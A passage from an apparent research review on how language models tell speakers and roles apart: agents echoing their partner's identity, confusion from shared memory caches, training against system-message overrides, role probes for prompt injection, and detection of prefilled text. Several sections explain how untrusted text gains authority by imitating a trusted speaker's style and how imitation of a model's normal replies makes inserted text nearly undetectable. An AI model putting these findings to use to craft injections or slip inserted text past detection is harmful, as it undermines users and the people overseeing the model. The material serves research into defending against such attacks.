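Another kind of reminder failed. Every few turns, the program added the agent's identity instruction to the end of the agent's latest message in the history. Because the reminder was under the assistant label, it looked like the agent's own writing. The agent then copied it into later messages, where its partner could read it. One customer agent said it had saved the hotel guest's booking, offered further help, and finished with a heading about its identity and the sentence "You are a customer agent." The role field avoids this by keeping the identity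 statement out of the message.

A developer can combine these measures. The program should record who actually wrote each message and give each agent a history with consistent labels. The agent can then restate its role in a private field, and a separate check can flag messages that suit the other side. For important decisions, such as accepting a fare, the program can compare the offer with the client's limits without determining which role the agent is speaking in.

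### Evidence from newer models

*Echoing* tested models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5 already echoed rarely, but a non-exhaustive search found no echoing rates for models released in 2026, so it isn't clear whether the problem has become rarer overall.

Newer bargaining studies provide indirect evidence. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reached an agreement in 98.2% of price negotiations where a worthwhile deal was possible and in none where it wasn't. An agent that had adopted its partner's goals would probably have accepted some bad deals. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), the same model closed 98.8% of deals when the seller didn't know the buyer's limit, and GPT-5.5 closed all of them when the buyer didn't know the seller's. These deal rates are weak evidence about echoing, since most agents in the earlier study completed their deals too. The agents also replied in separate fields for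 the message, the action and the price, which may have helped them stay in role.

A different kind of identity loss still occurs. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examined a long-running agent with an assigned persona, in a harness whose default assistant was Claude. When an automatic event triggered the agent and no earlier human conversation anchored the persona, the agent showed an identity failure in 37 of 40 sessions. It showed none in 46 tests with such a conversation. Removing a name from the triggering message stopped the visible confusion, but when asked who they were, all ten agents said they were Claude.

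These agents returned to the harness's default identity, so they weren't echoing. The result still matters for measuring echoing, because a judge that reads only the ordinary conversation could miss that an agent has lost its assigned identity. Researchers could also ask the agent directly whom it represents and what it is trying to achieve.

### Agents that share memory

Some newer systems let agents exchange internal states instead of text. As a model processes text, it stores numbers for each token in a key-value cache, which its attention uses later. Another copy of the model can read this cache directly, so it receives its partner's information without a new message or a role label showing where the information came from.

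Xu (2026), in *Mine or Yours?*, tested whether a model can still tell its own instructions from its partner's. Two copies of a model each read a private card about choosing a delivery service. In one example, the receiver's card told it to prioritize reliability, while its partner's card prioritized speed and mentioned a $6 surcharge on Thursdays. The receiver then read its partner's cache alongside its own. At each attention step, the combined output was:

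o = (1 − β) × own output + β × partner's output

β is the partner's share of the total attention. In the main test, the two caches had equal weight, so β depended on how strongly the model attended to each.

Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B always gave the right surcharge, which they could have learned only from the partner. But when Xu asked which priority they had received at the start, they named the partner's about half the time. One would expect this rate from a model that ignored ownership, because each priority was the receiver's own as often as the partner's. The cache contained the partner's name, and rewriting the card to say that the named partner had received the priority barely helped.

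| How the partner's information arrived | Qwen claims the partner's priority (%) | Llama claims the partner's priority (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cache at the same positions as the receiver's own text | 49.3 | 49.1 |
| The same positions, with double weight for the partner | 95.8 | 85.1 |
| Cache placed before the receiver's own text | 5.0 | 43.4 |
| Text message without the partner's name | 14.6 | 0 |
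| Text message signed by the partner | 0 | 0 |

The text messages contained only a short reflection, not everything in the partner's cache, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using text. Moving the cache kept the content the same, so it does isolate the effect of position. The move nearly solved the problem in Qwen but not in Llama. Even in Qwen, the model didn't get better at telling whose priority was whose, since the receiver also became less likely to name the partner's priority when asked about the partner.

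Such a link between the two negotiating agents could make the passenger's agent treat the airline's goal of earning more as its own. Asking the agent whether this has happened is unlikely to reveal it. When Xu asked the receiver whether someone else's memory had entered its own, it said yes about as often when given a copy of its own memory as when given its partner's.

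## Whether role labels or writing style decide who seems to be speaking

A model can use several cues to work out who is speaking, including the role label, the style of the text and its position, which affected Qwen's answers in the shared-memory test. These cues nearly always agree in ordinary training conversations. A system message has the system label, comes first and reads like instructions. The passenger's message about the cancelled flight has the user label, comes later and sounds like a customer.

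A simplified model shows why this is a problem. Suppose a network decides whether a message comes from the user or the system by adding up three cues, each worth +1 if it points to the user and −1 if it points to the system:

score = a × label + b × position + c × style

If the cues always agree, every user message scores a + b + c and every system message scores the negative of that. A network that relies entirely on the label then makes the same predictions as one that relies entirely on style, so training does not favor either. Their predictions differ only when the cues conflict. A message with the system's label but the user's position and style scores b + c − a, so the label determines the predicted speaker only if a is greater than b + c. Researchers therefore have to create such conflicts to find out which cues a model has learned to use.

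### Training a model to separate the system from the user

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang and colleagues used the rule that the model should follow the system message and treat the user's message only as material to work on. In one example, the system message is an instruction to classify whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical. If the user then writes "What if humans could live forever?", the correct output is "Hypothetical", not a discussion of immortality.

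The researchers had reason to doubt that existing training methods taught this distinction. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data meant to teach it which roles have priority. Then they gave it system messages that told it to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice, and added a sentence that cancelled the restriction. The added sentence should make the model more willing to answer only when it appears in the system message. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system message. Without this training, the rates were 100% and 74%, so the training had made the model less sensitive to the source of the sentence.

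For their main experiments, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples with 50 different system messages. The training data contained no attempts to override the system message, so the model couldn't do well just by learning to recognize them. They then tested the model on a new task, checking passwords, using user messages from two online games in which players try to get a model to ignore its instructions. Before training, the model kept to its task in at most 10% of cases. Afterwards, it did so in 86% to 90% of cases on two sets of messages from the game Gandalf, but in only 33% on two sets from Tensor Trust.

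### Two shortcuts

Some of the remaining errors involved tasks like those in the training data. For example, when a user's message asked for a grammar check, the model did the grammar check instead of its assigned task. These errors led to the swap test described earlier, which showed that the model had learned to do certain kinds of tasks regardless of who asked for them.

Wang and colleagues then added training examples that swapped the contents of the system and user messages. The model had to obey whatever the system message now contained and ignore the request in the user message. This broke the link between role and type of task, and the model's scores rose on all four sets of messages.

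But the retrained model relied on another shortcut. Real system messages often begin with general remarks such as "You are an AI assistant" before they state the task. When the researchers put such remarks before the task, the model became much more likely to follow the user's message instead of the task. The remarks did less harm when they came after the task. In a version of the test where the correct answer was always "Yes" or "No", adding the first few sentences reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to below 50%.

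The added remarks changed both the meaning of the system message and the position of the task within it. To separate the two effects, the researchers inserted blank tokens instead of sentences. In another test, they inserted nothing and changed only the numbers that mark each token's position. In both tests, the further the task was from the start of the text, the less the model treated it as an instruction. The model had apparently learned to follow whatever came first and to give everything after it about equal weight.

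Wang and colleagues suspect that this shortcut is easy to learn because pretrained models are already good at recognizing the first tokens of a text. Pretraining data contains far less text with chat markers. Adding training examples with general remarks at the start reduced the problem, but the researchers point out that developers can fix a shortcut this way only after finding it.

### A gap between the speakers

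Their alternative was to make the boundary between the roles more conspicuous. If the last token of the system message has position number k, the first token of the user's message would normally be k + 1. In position-enhanced fine-tuning, it becomes:

first user position = k + 1 + d

If the system message ends at position 40 and the gap d is 512, the user's message starts at position 553 instead of 41. Llama's attention depends on the difference between two tokens' position numbers, so the gap adds d to the distance between every system token and every user token without changing distances within either message.

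The table shows how often Llama kept to its task after different kinds of training. In the "trained markers" column, the training also adjusted Llama's representation of the control tokens around the role labels.

| User messages | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Trained markers (%) | Position gap (%) | Exchanged examples, no gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, first set | 90 | 93 | 85 | 94 |
| Gandalf, second set | 86 | 89 | 94 | 94 |
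| Tensor Trust, first set | 33 | 35 | 62 | 96 |
| Tensor Trust, second set | 33 | 32 | 37 | 72 |

The gap raised Llama's average from about 61% to 70% and Gemma-2-9B's from about 77% to 85%. Training the markers barely helped Llama. Exchanged examples raised Llama's average to 89%, so the gap does not replace the need for training data in which the cues conflict. When the researchers trained on exchanged examples and put general remarks before the task, models in both families consistently did better with the gap than without it. With ordinary passwords, the gap lowered Llama's accuracy only slightly, from 98% to between 96% and 97%.

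The gap gives the model another position cue rather than teaching it to read the label. This cue is reliable because the software sets it and the text of a message can't change it. The experiments had only one boundary, between a system message and a user message. A long conversation would have many, and it isn't clear how well a model could tell several speakers apart by gaps alone.

Other methods mark every token with its role. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a learned vector to the list of numbers that represents each token at the network's input:

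input = token vector + role vector

When role vectors are added at the input, the token "refund" enters the network as slightly different numbers depending on whether it comes from the system, the user, outside data or the model's own output. *ASIDE* (2025) applies a fixed rotation to the vectors of all tokens that count as data. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) supplies the role signal again at every layer, so it doesn't have to persist from the input through the earlier layers. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still uses the first method, combining it with twelve new control tokens to distinguish five levels of authority in Llama-3.1-8B. All these methods depend on the harness tracking where each piece of text came from. Wang and colleagues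 suggest using tests like theirs to check whether role vectors really separate roles or only improve scores on familiar attacks.

### Measuring the role inside the model

A model's output doesn't always show why the model ignored a role label. The model may have misidentified the speaker, or identified the speaker correctly and followed the wrong speaker anyway. To investigate this, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained role probes in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. These are simple classifiers that estimate from a token's activations which role label surrounds it.

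Such a classifier, if trained on real conversations, could learn to recognize a user's style instead of the user label. Ye and colleagues therefore took 250 passages of ordinary web text and put each one under five labels: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The reasoning label marks the working-out that some models write before their reply. Since the five copies had the same words, the classifier could tell them apart only by the label's effect. The researchers left out the label tokens themselves and added random filler where needed, so that the classifier couldn't infer the label from position.

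For a token with activations h, the probe gives each role r a probability:

P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ · h + bₛ)

The probe learns the weights wᵣ and bᵣ, and the denominator sums over all the roles, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Ye and colleagues applied the probes to an ordinary conversation in which a user asked OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes, then where and when a beginner in Austin, Texas, should plant them. Before each reply, the model wrote reasoning such as "The user wants a concise yet informative answer". The researchers ran this text through the model once with the correct labels, once with no labels, and once with the whole conversation labelled as a single user message.

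| Average probability of the original role | Correct labels (%) | No labels (%) | Everything labelled as user (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 85 | 83 | 85 |
| User's messages | 74 | 75 | 82 |
| Assistant's replies | 96 | 92 | 92 |

Removing the labels hardly changed the results. When the reasoning was under the user label, the probe gave the user role an average probability of only 2%. Ye and colleagues conclude that reasoning-like style and the reasoning label activate the same internal feature, and that style has the stronger effect when the two conflict. This matters for security because text from an untrusted source may gain a trusted speaker's authority by sounding like that speaker.

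The low probability for the user role doesn't prove that the model no longer represented the label. A user's message can be written in the style of reasoning, for instance when someone pastes in a transcript. Because the probe's probabilities add up to 1, it can't give a high probability to both the user and reasoning roles. A second probe, trained on reasoning-style text under different labels, might still find the user label in the same activations. gpt-oss-20b is also a favourable case for this method, since Ye and colleagues say it separates all the roles especially well, while many other models separate reasoning less clearly. Mogford, who replicated the main results, couldn't determine whether the direction the probes measure affects behaviour, and one of the paper's authors described it as a downstream measurement of the model's sense of role.

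### When the label changes what a model does

Moving a message to another label can change whether a model points out a mistake in it, so style does not always outweigh the label. *The Self-Correction Illusion* gave models problems in which their own earlier reasoning contained a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and asked them to check their work. In some versions, the researchers first repeated the false statement word for word under another label. The table shows how often five models explicitly rejected the statement in maths problems, with 30 problems per model.

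| Model | Not repeated (%) | Repeated as user message (%) | Repeated as tool result (%) | Repeated in system memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 60.0 | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16.7 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 70.0 |
| Phi-4-14B | 20.0 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 40.0 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 83.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.3 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 93.3 |

The first column differs from the others in more than the label, because the statement appears once there and twice in the others. Repeating it and setting it apart from the surrounding reasoning may make it easier to reject. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-72B, brackets or tags without a role accounted for part of the increase, and the role label added more. It is fairer to compare only the three versions that repeat the statement. Among these, the choice of label made a very large difference for Llama but almost none for Claude Sonnet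 4, so most of Claude's improvement probably came from the repetition. The models also often reached the right final answer without mentioning the mistake, so the label affected what they said about the error more than whether they could solve the problem.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, used only one copy of each error. It was either at the start of the assistant's reply, as a prefill, or in the user's message. The "blind spot" is the relative loss of accuracy when the error is the assistant's:

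blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the assistant's reply / accuracy with it in the user's message)

A model that reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the error is in the user's message, but in 20% when it is in the model's own reply, has a blind spot of 75%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Tsui also averaged the difference in activations between the two versions, much as Jeong and colleagues did to obtain their user role vector. Shifting two small models' activations towards the user's version made them correct more of the errors in their own replies, which is some evidence that a model's internal representation of role affects its behaviour.

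Here too, the label is not the only difference, because the model starts a new reply when the error is in the user's message but has to interrupt itself when the error is in its own reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate this difference from the effect of the label. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%, but it hardly moved the activations in the direction associated with the user's role. Models trained to reason had little or no blind spot. Much of the effect may therefore come from a lack of practice at interrupting a reply rather than from treating the assistant's statements as true.

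These results don't necessarily conflict with the role probes. A line of arithmetic has almost no style, so little besides its label and position indicates who is speaking, whereas the style of "The user wants a concise yet informative answer" strongly suggests a model's reasoning. Testing this explanation would require presenting the same false statement in several styles under several labels.

### The present speaker and the other speaker

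To predict a conversation, a model has to keep track of two speakers who take turns. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) investigated how Claude Sonnet 4.5 keeps track of each speaker's emotions. They stress that representing an emotion doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

The researchers had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, with a randomly chosen emotion for each, such as an excited person and a melancholy assistant. They then measured Claude's activations separately on the two speakers' turns. For each of 171 emotions, this gave four directions in the activations:

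| | During the user's turn | During the assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
| User's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

Claude represented the user's anger during the user's turn in much the same way as the assistant's anger during the assistant's turn. Its representations of the user's anger during the assistant's turn and the assistant's anger during the user's turn were also similar. Claude therefore did not have one representation for the user's emotions and another for the assistant's, which would have made the directions for the user's anger similar in both turns, and likewise for the assistant's. The directions for the present speaker's anger and the other speaker's anger were nearly perpendicular, so the model can represent one with little effect on the other.

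Claude reuses these representations across the user and the assistant, and they aren't limited to those two roles. Replacing the names "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names for two people produced very similar directions. The other speaker's representation also seemed to include how the present speaker might react. In the flight conversation, Claude would represent the passenger's frustration differently while processing the complaint than while writing the reply.

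This experiment shows what Claude does once it has identified the turns, but not how it identifies them, because the names, order and content all indicated the same speaker for each turn. Combining this experiment with the gardening test, for example by putting an angry customer's words under the assistant label, would show which cue Claude uses to identify the current speaker.

Similarly, *Slot Machines* (2026) found that when the user or the assistant described themselves, the models represented those traits in mostly the same way as a third person's. This doesn't rule out a marker on the messages themselves, such as the self-index that Li and colleagues tested for.

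Sharing representations between speakers may also make it easier for the assistant's traits to affect the user's turn. In Nguyen's coin-flip test, the more models disliked a harmful task as assistants, the more it tended to bias their predictions of the user's next word, with a correlation of 0.62 across six models. The bias appeared mainly in the second half of the network, and in two Qwen models only in about the last quarter of the layers. Nguyen considers whether the assistant character has spread beyond its own turns or post-training has given preferences to the whole network, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

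### The assistant, a persona and a character in a story

One role label can also cover several speakers. A chat model writes under the assistant label when it answers as itself, when it plays a janitor and when it tells a story about one. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for differences between these cases in Gemma-3-4B's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features have a recognizable meaning, such as a formal tone or the topic of machinery.

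The researchers collected 42,500 responses, mostly to emotional messages. Gemma answered as the ordinary assistant, played a character (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog called Poppy), or wrote a story. The researchers counted a feature as present in one of these settings if its average activity there was at least half of its highest average in any setting. The table shows how many features each pair of settings shared at an early, a middle and a late layer.

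| Settings | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant and personas | 30 | 44 | 24 |
| Personas and stories | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| Assistant and stories | 1 | 7 | 4 |

The personas shared far more features with the assistant than story characters did. One feature that made Gemma acknowledge the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of responses from the assistant and from each persona, including the dog. Even a feature for being Google's language model was active in 11% to 68% of the personas' responses. In stories, such features were almost always inactive in the middle and late layers. The personas became more distinct in the later layers, as features for their style and subject matter appeared.

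Danilov and colleagues also found two features that seem to control whether the model speaks as a character or as an assistant describing one. One was active in all the stories and in nearly all responses from the janitor, the robot and the dog, but in only 45% of the teacher's and 4.3% of the assistant's. It was also active in 23% of the assistant's replies to users who expressed stress, and in some of these Gemma added theatrical language or stage directions that nobody had requested. Suppressing both features made Gemma introduce its story or performance as an assistant would. The researchers found similar features in Llama-3.1-8B, which drifted into the theatrical style over several turns, while Gemma adopted it immediately.

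The counts in the table leave out some of what the settings have in common, because the researchers first discarded features that were about equally active in all of them. The tasks also differed in more than the speaker. The assistant and the personas were answering someone who had expressed an emotion, while the story had no such person to comfort or help.

Even so, the shared features suggest one reason why assistants told to play a user return to assisting. The instruction may add a character without removing the assistant's habits. This remains a guess, because none of the four personas was a user of an AI system. One test would be to ask a model to write the passenger's next message as a line in a story, instead of telling it to be the passenger. If story characters lack the assistant's traits, the message should sound less like an assistant.

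## Whether models recognize their own messages

A model's ability to track which messages the conversation assigns to it is separate from its ability to tell its own text from inserted text, and a model could have either without the other. Suppose a developer prefills the assistant's turn with "You can ask the airline for a full refund," and the passenger later asks who gave that advice. A model that relies on the speaker labels should answer that it did, while one that can recognize text it generated should answer that someone else wrote it.

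### One text under three labels

Li and colleagues used the label swap to study messages attributed to the model. They wrote 150 short, neutral texts, such as a description of a ledger page with three entries. The texts contained no "I" or "you", no role names and no instructions, so the wording didn't suggest who had written them. The researchers put each text under an assistant, a user and a system label, usually as the first message of the conversation. They then asked the model, in a user message, whether it, the user or the system had written the text.

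The researchers use "self-index" for internal states that mark a message as belonging to the model's own role, and "self-reference" for the model's ability to recognize the message as its own. They leave aside whether a model has any experience of being a self.

To find a self-index, they compared the model's activations for the three versions of a text:

R_A = D_US / [(D_AU + D_AS) / 2]

D_US is the distance between the user and system versions, and D_AU and D_AS are their distances from the assistant version. If the user and system versions are 2 units apart and the assistant version is 8 units from each, R_A is 0.25. The same ratio for the user version is 8 / [(8 + 2) / 2] = 1.6. A layer carries the self-index if the assistant's ratio is the smallest for at least 80% of the 75 texts set aside for testing. A model has a self-index if at least one layer beyond the first third of the network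 carries it.

Li and colleagues also measured how much the label affects the model's next-token predictions within the message. In models that recognized their own messages, switching between the assistant label and another label changed the predictions about five times as much as switching between user and system. In models without a self-index, it changed them about half as much.

The third measure is how much of the difference between two versions remains by the end of the message. In Qwen3.8-27B, 99% of the difference between the assistant version and the others remained, while the difference between the user and system versions halved. Changing one ordinary word before the text, such as "hospital" to "school", made a difference that shrank to 39%. All three measures describe the same difference in activations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent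 tests.

### Which models recognize their messages

Of the 25 open-weight models in the main test, 13 had a self-index, and seven of those also recognized their own messages. The other 12 had neither ability. If the two abilities were unrelated, all seven models that recognized their own messages would be among the 13 with a self-index only about 0.4% of the time. This calculation treats the models as independent, but the seven include two Qwen3.8 models and two gpt-oss models, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the 0.4% figure suggests.

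Without reasoning first, Qwen3.8-27B gave the answer "you" a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for the others. The table shows how often each of the seven models identified a message as its own. The figures in every row but the first come from the models' reasoning modes, although MiMo wrote no reasoning.

| Model | Own messages claimed (%) | Others' messages claimed, at most (%) |
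|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 77 | 7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 96 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 97 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 66 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46 | 3 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 35 | 12 |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 17 | 5 |

To count as recognizing its messages, a model had to claim its own at least ten percentage points more often than anyone else's. This is a low threshold. EXAONE met it while claiming only 17% of its own messages, when guessing among the three options would have led it to claim a third.

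The count also depends on who speaks first. Chats rarely begin with the assistant, so Li and colleagues ran a second test that began with a user's request. Gemma-4-31B had neither ability in the main test but had both in this one. Again, no model recognized its own messages without a self-index.

Li and colleagues found that the self-index had no relation to a model's scores on difficult science questions and only a partial relation to its total size. Two models with 9 billion parameters had the self-index at every layer, while five with 27 to 36 billion didn't have it at any layer.

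### Labels and extra formatting

The chat templates of all seven models add something to earlier assistant messages besides the label, such as an empty reasoning block. When Li and colleagues removed this block for Qwen3.8-27B, the probability that it claimed its own messages when answering without reasoning fell from 0.79 to 0.10, so these answers depended heavily on the block. With reasoning, it still claimed 63% of them. Hiding the extra formatting lowered gpt-oss-20b's rate from 77% to 61% but hardly changed the rate of the larger gpt-oss-120b. Gemma's template adds no such formatting, so a model can recognize its own messages without it.

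Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B have the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B but no self-index. Li and colleagues suspect that the self-index develops when training rewards an agent for keeping its own records apart from tool results and user messages. The older models' templates also lack the reasoning block, which may also explain the difference, but not all of it. Even without the block, Qwen3.8-27B identified 63% of its messages as its own after reasoning, while Qwen3.6-27B identified none. A better test would compare versions of one model from before and after agent training, using the same template.

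### Removing and adding the self-index

Li and colleagues then edited the self-index in six of the seven models, testing Qwen3.8-27B both with and without reasoning. At each layer, they found the eight directions in which the assistant version of a text differed most from the user version. They then gave one version the other's values along those directions:

x′ = x + (yB − xB)Bᵀ

Here x is the model's internal state for the version being edited, y is its state for the same text under the other label, and B contains the eight directions. The edit changes x only along those directions.

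After an edit gave the models' own messages the user's values, every model claimed at most 7% of them. The reverse edit had a less consistent effect. It raised the share of the user's messages that models claimed from 0% to about 46% in gpt-oss-20b and from 4% to about 53% in Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, but only to about 3% in GLM-5.3-Flash. Editing eight random directions instead changed the rates by at most 15 percentage points. The edits didn't seem to damage the models in general, since the models still answered at least 93% of questions correctly when asked to multiply two numbers or find the last number in the message.

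The researchers chose the directions in which the two versions differ most, so some effect was likely. The more informative results are that so few directions were enough and that other abilities survived. The experiment shows that these models use an internal mark of the assistant's role to answer the question, but not that they have any broader concept of themselves.

### A game that never asks who wrote a message

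Li and colleagues designed a number-guessing game in which the model has to recognize its own messages but is never asked who wrote them. They avoided asking because a direct question might bring out an ability that models never otherwise use.

The system message explains the rules of a game in which one player, the setter, secretly chooses a number and the other guesses it. The guesser may reply only with a guess, and a setter waiting for a guess may reply only "Go ahead". After the user suggests a game, a message reads, "I'm the setter for this game." The user then tells the model that it is its turn.

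If the announcement is under the assistant label, the model is the setter and should reply "Go ahead". If the same words are under the user label, the user is the setter and the model should guess a number. To choose the right move, the model has to work out whom "I" refers to and apply the rules.

Two models, MiMo and EXAONE, acted as the setter almost every time, regardless of who had made the announcement. The other models told the two cases apart perfectly in a trial of eight games. Li and colleagues then edited the self-index and measured how often the model acted as the setter. They used two system messages, and the second also told the model to answer questions that weren't moves in the game. The table gives the change in that rate, in percentage points, for the first and second system messages.

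| Model | Self-index removed from the model's announcement | Self-index added to the user's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 0 / 0 | +5 / +25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | −41 / −4 | 0 / 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −53 / −36 | +56 / +72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | – / −100 | – / +20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −8 / 0 | +52 / +66 |

Li and colleagues left out gpt-oss-120b under the first system message because it failed a check on whether it could answer a simple question about the game.

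Every change was in the predicted direction, and random edits had almost no effect. The self-index therefore influences what a model does, not only how it answers questions about authorship. But removing it from Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning off had no effect on the game, although the same kind of edit had eliminated that model's claims of authorship. The edits did not change the role label, so the model may have used the label in some other way.

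### How models react to text they generated

Li and colleagues wrote the test messages themselves, so a model that correctly recognized it hadn't generated them would have failed the test. Other researchers have studied whether models can recognize text they generated.

Early results conflicted. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), one group found that models had some ability to pick out their own text, while another found that they picked the answer they considered best. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models. With ten possible authors, always answering "no" to "Did you write this?" would be right 90% of the time, and most models did worse. When asked which of the ten had written a text, they performed close to chance.

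The format of the test affects how well models recognize their own text. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked their own text from a pair at least about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When models had to judge one text at a time, most scored near 50%, although Claude Opus 4.1 still did well in three subject areas.

A model might also react to its own text without being able to identify it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how confidently models continue a text, using the entropy of their next-token predictions:

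H = −Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ

Here pᵥ is the probability of token v. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely.

Five assistants, including Llama-3.1-70B, answered the same 20 questions, on topics such as how vaccines work. Llama then read all the answers. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers, whether they were under the assistant label, under the user label or without a chat template. The gap between its own answers and the others was largest under the assistant label. The other four models were also most confident on their own answers, so Llama's answers weren't simply easier to predict. The researchers reported that entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text. The effect was almost absent in models with about two billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

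The effect seems to come from post-training. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3, the base model did not show it. After supervised fine-tuning, the model was more confident on its own text only under the assistant label. After the next stage, which used pairs of better and worse replies, the effect also appeared under the user label and without a template. Nguyen points out that OLMo's preference for harmless tasks began to affect its predictions of the user's words at the same stage.

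G. and Lindsey suggest that training only on the assistant's turns may help produce the effect, because it makes the model more confident on those turns than elsewhere. They didn't test this by training a model on both speakers' turns.

Part of the effect may not require the model to represent authorship. A token's surprise is the same quantity as its training loss, and a model's own text contains few surprising tokens. When the researchers shifted the model's activations towards states associated with high surprise, its next predictions became less certain. A model could therefore be more confident on its own text simply because the text keeps matching its predictions.

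### Reporting a prefill

G. and Lindsey also tested whether Llama could report a prefill. They told it there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer. It then had to answer a question and judge whether this had happened. For example, they asked it to think of a food and began its answer with "Haggis is".

In the five subject areas where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the model assigned a probability of 56% to 99% to the verdict "prefilled". These figures exclude three areas where detection was less reliable, so they don't measure the model's overall accuracy.

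To find out how the model decided whether its answer had been prefilled, the researchers replaced its stored activations for the open question with those for a request to describe haggis. The prefill now matched the request, and the probability of "prefilled" fell below 1% in four areas and to 16% in the fifth. When the model had chosen its own topic, a similar replacement could make it report a prefill when there was none. Both edits worked even when made after the answer was complete.

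G. and Lindsey conclude that the model compares its answer with an intention it stored while reading the question. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* proposes a similar explanation for how models tell intended output from unintended output. But replacing the stored activations also changes the model's information about what the user asked, so the model may be checking whether the answer fits the question, which it could do without remembering any intention.

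The verdict doesn't seem to depend on surprise. When G. and Lindsey applied only the part of the edit that involved surprise or entropy, the verdict stayed the same, while the rest of the edit had the full effect. A model may therefore use one mechanism to continue its own text more confidently and another to report a prefill.

### Prefill awareness in newer models

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested a wider range of models, including commercial ones. They started with harmless choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games, and kept only the questions a model answered the same way across seven wordings. Eight models had enough stable preferences for the experiment.

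The researchers then inserted text supporting the option the model didn't prefer, as the start of its reasoning, the first words of its reply, or a complete earlier reply. In the main experiment, the model under test had written this text itself when instructed to in a separate conversation. The experiment therefore tested whether a model could tell that text in its own style came from outside the current conversation.

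Afterwards, they asked the model whether all its earlier messages were its own. They scored the answers by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ [P("mine" | own text) + P("not mine" | inserted text)]

Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never rejected its own text. Its balanced accuracy was therefore 55% to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing or always giving the same answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89% of inserted reasoning and 66% of inserted openings. Four of the eight models detected almost nothing.

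Models also returned to their usual preference without reporting an insertion. When a position was inserted into its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 ended up rejecting it 49% of the time. Across the models, rejecting the inserted position had almost no correlation with detecting the insertion (0.08).

The style of the inserted text mainly affected whether models detected it, while its content mainly affected whether they resisted it. When another model rephrased the text, the odds of detection rose about fivefold for Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 but didn't change for Gemini 3 Flash. Rephrasing had a small and inconsistent effect on resistance, which depended much more on whether the text argued against the model's preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5's detection of inserted reasoning fell from 89% to 4% when the text's author first saw five of the model's normal replies to imitate.

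A model may reject inserted text because it disagrees with it, without recognizing that it was inserted. On questions about ethics and power-seeking, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted inserted reasoning in 87% of cases, but its balanced accuracy at detecting the insertion was only 53%. It sometimes described the inserted answer as its own mistake, such as "overthinking".

### How the wording changes the result

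In the standard question, the model was told about prefill attacks and had to answer immediately. Other versions asked only whether the model had written every word, let it reason before answering, or described how prefilling works and what signs to look for. For reasoning inserted into Claude Opus 4.5's turn, balanced accuracy rose from 72% with the standard question to 86% with the detailed description and 96% with reasoning. For a complete earlier reply, it rose from near chance to about 70% with either change. Accuracy was always lowest with the question that didn't mention prefilling.

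The effect was less predictable when the researchers showed models long records of work on software bugs, some by the same model and some by others. These are the balanced accuracies for four versions of the question, rounded to whole numbers:

| Model | No mention of insertion (%) | Standard (%) | Detailed description (%) | Reasoning first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54 | 80 | 77 | 52 |
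| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53 | 54 | 86 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 71 | 67 | 81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42 | 41 | 58 | 55 |
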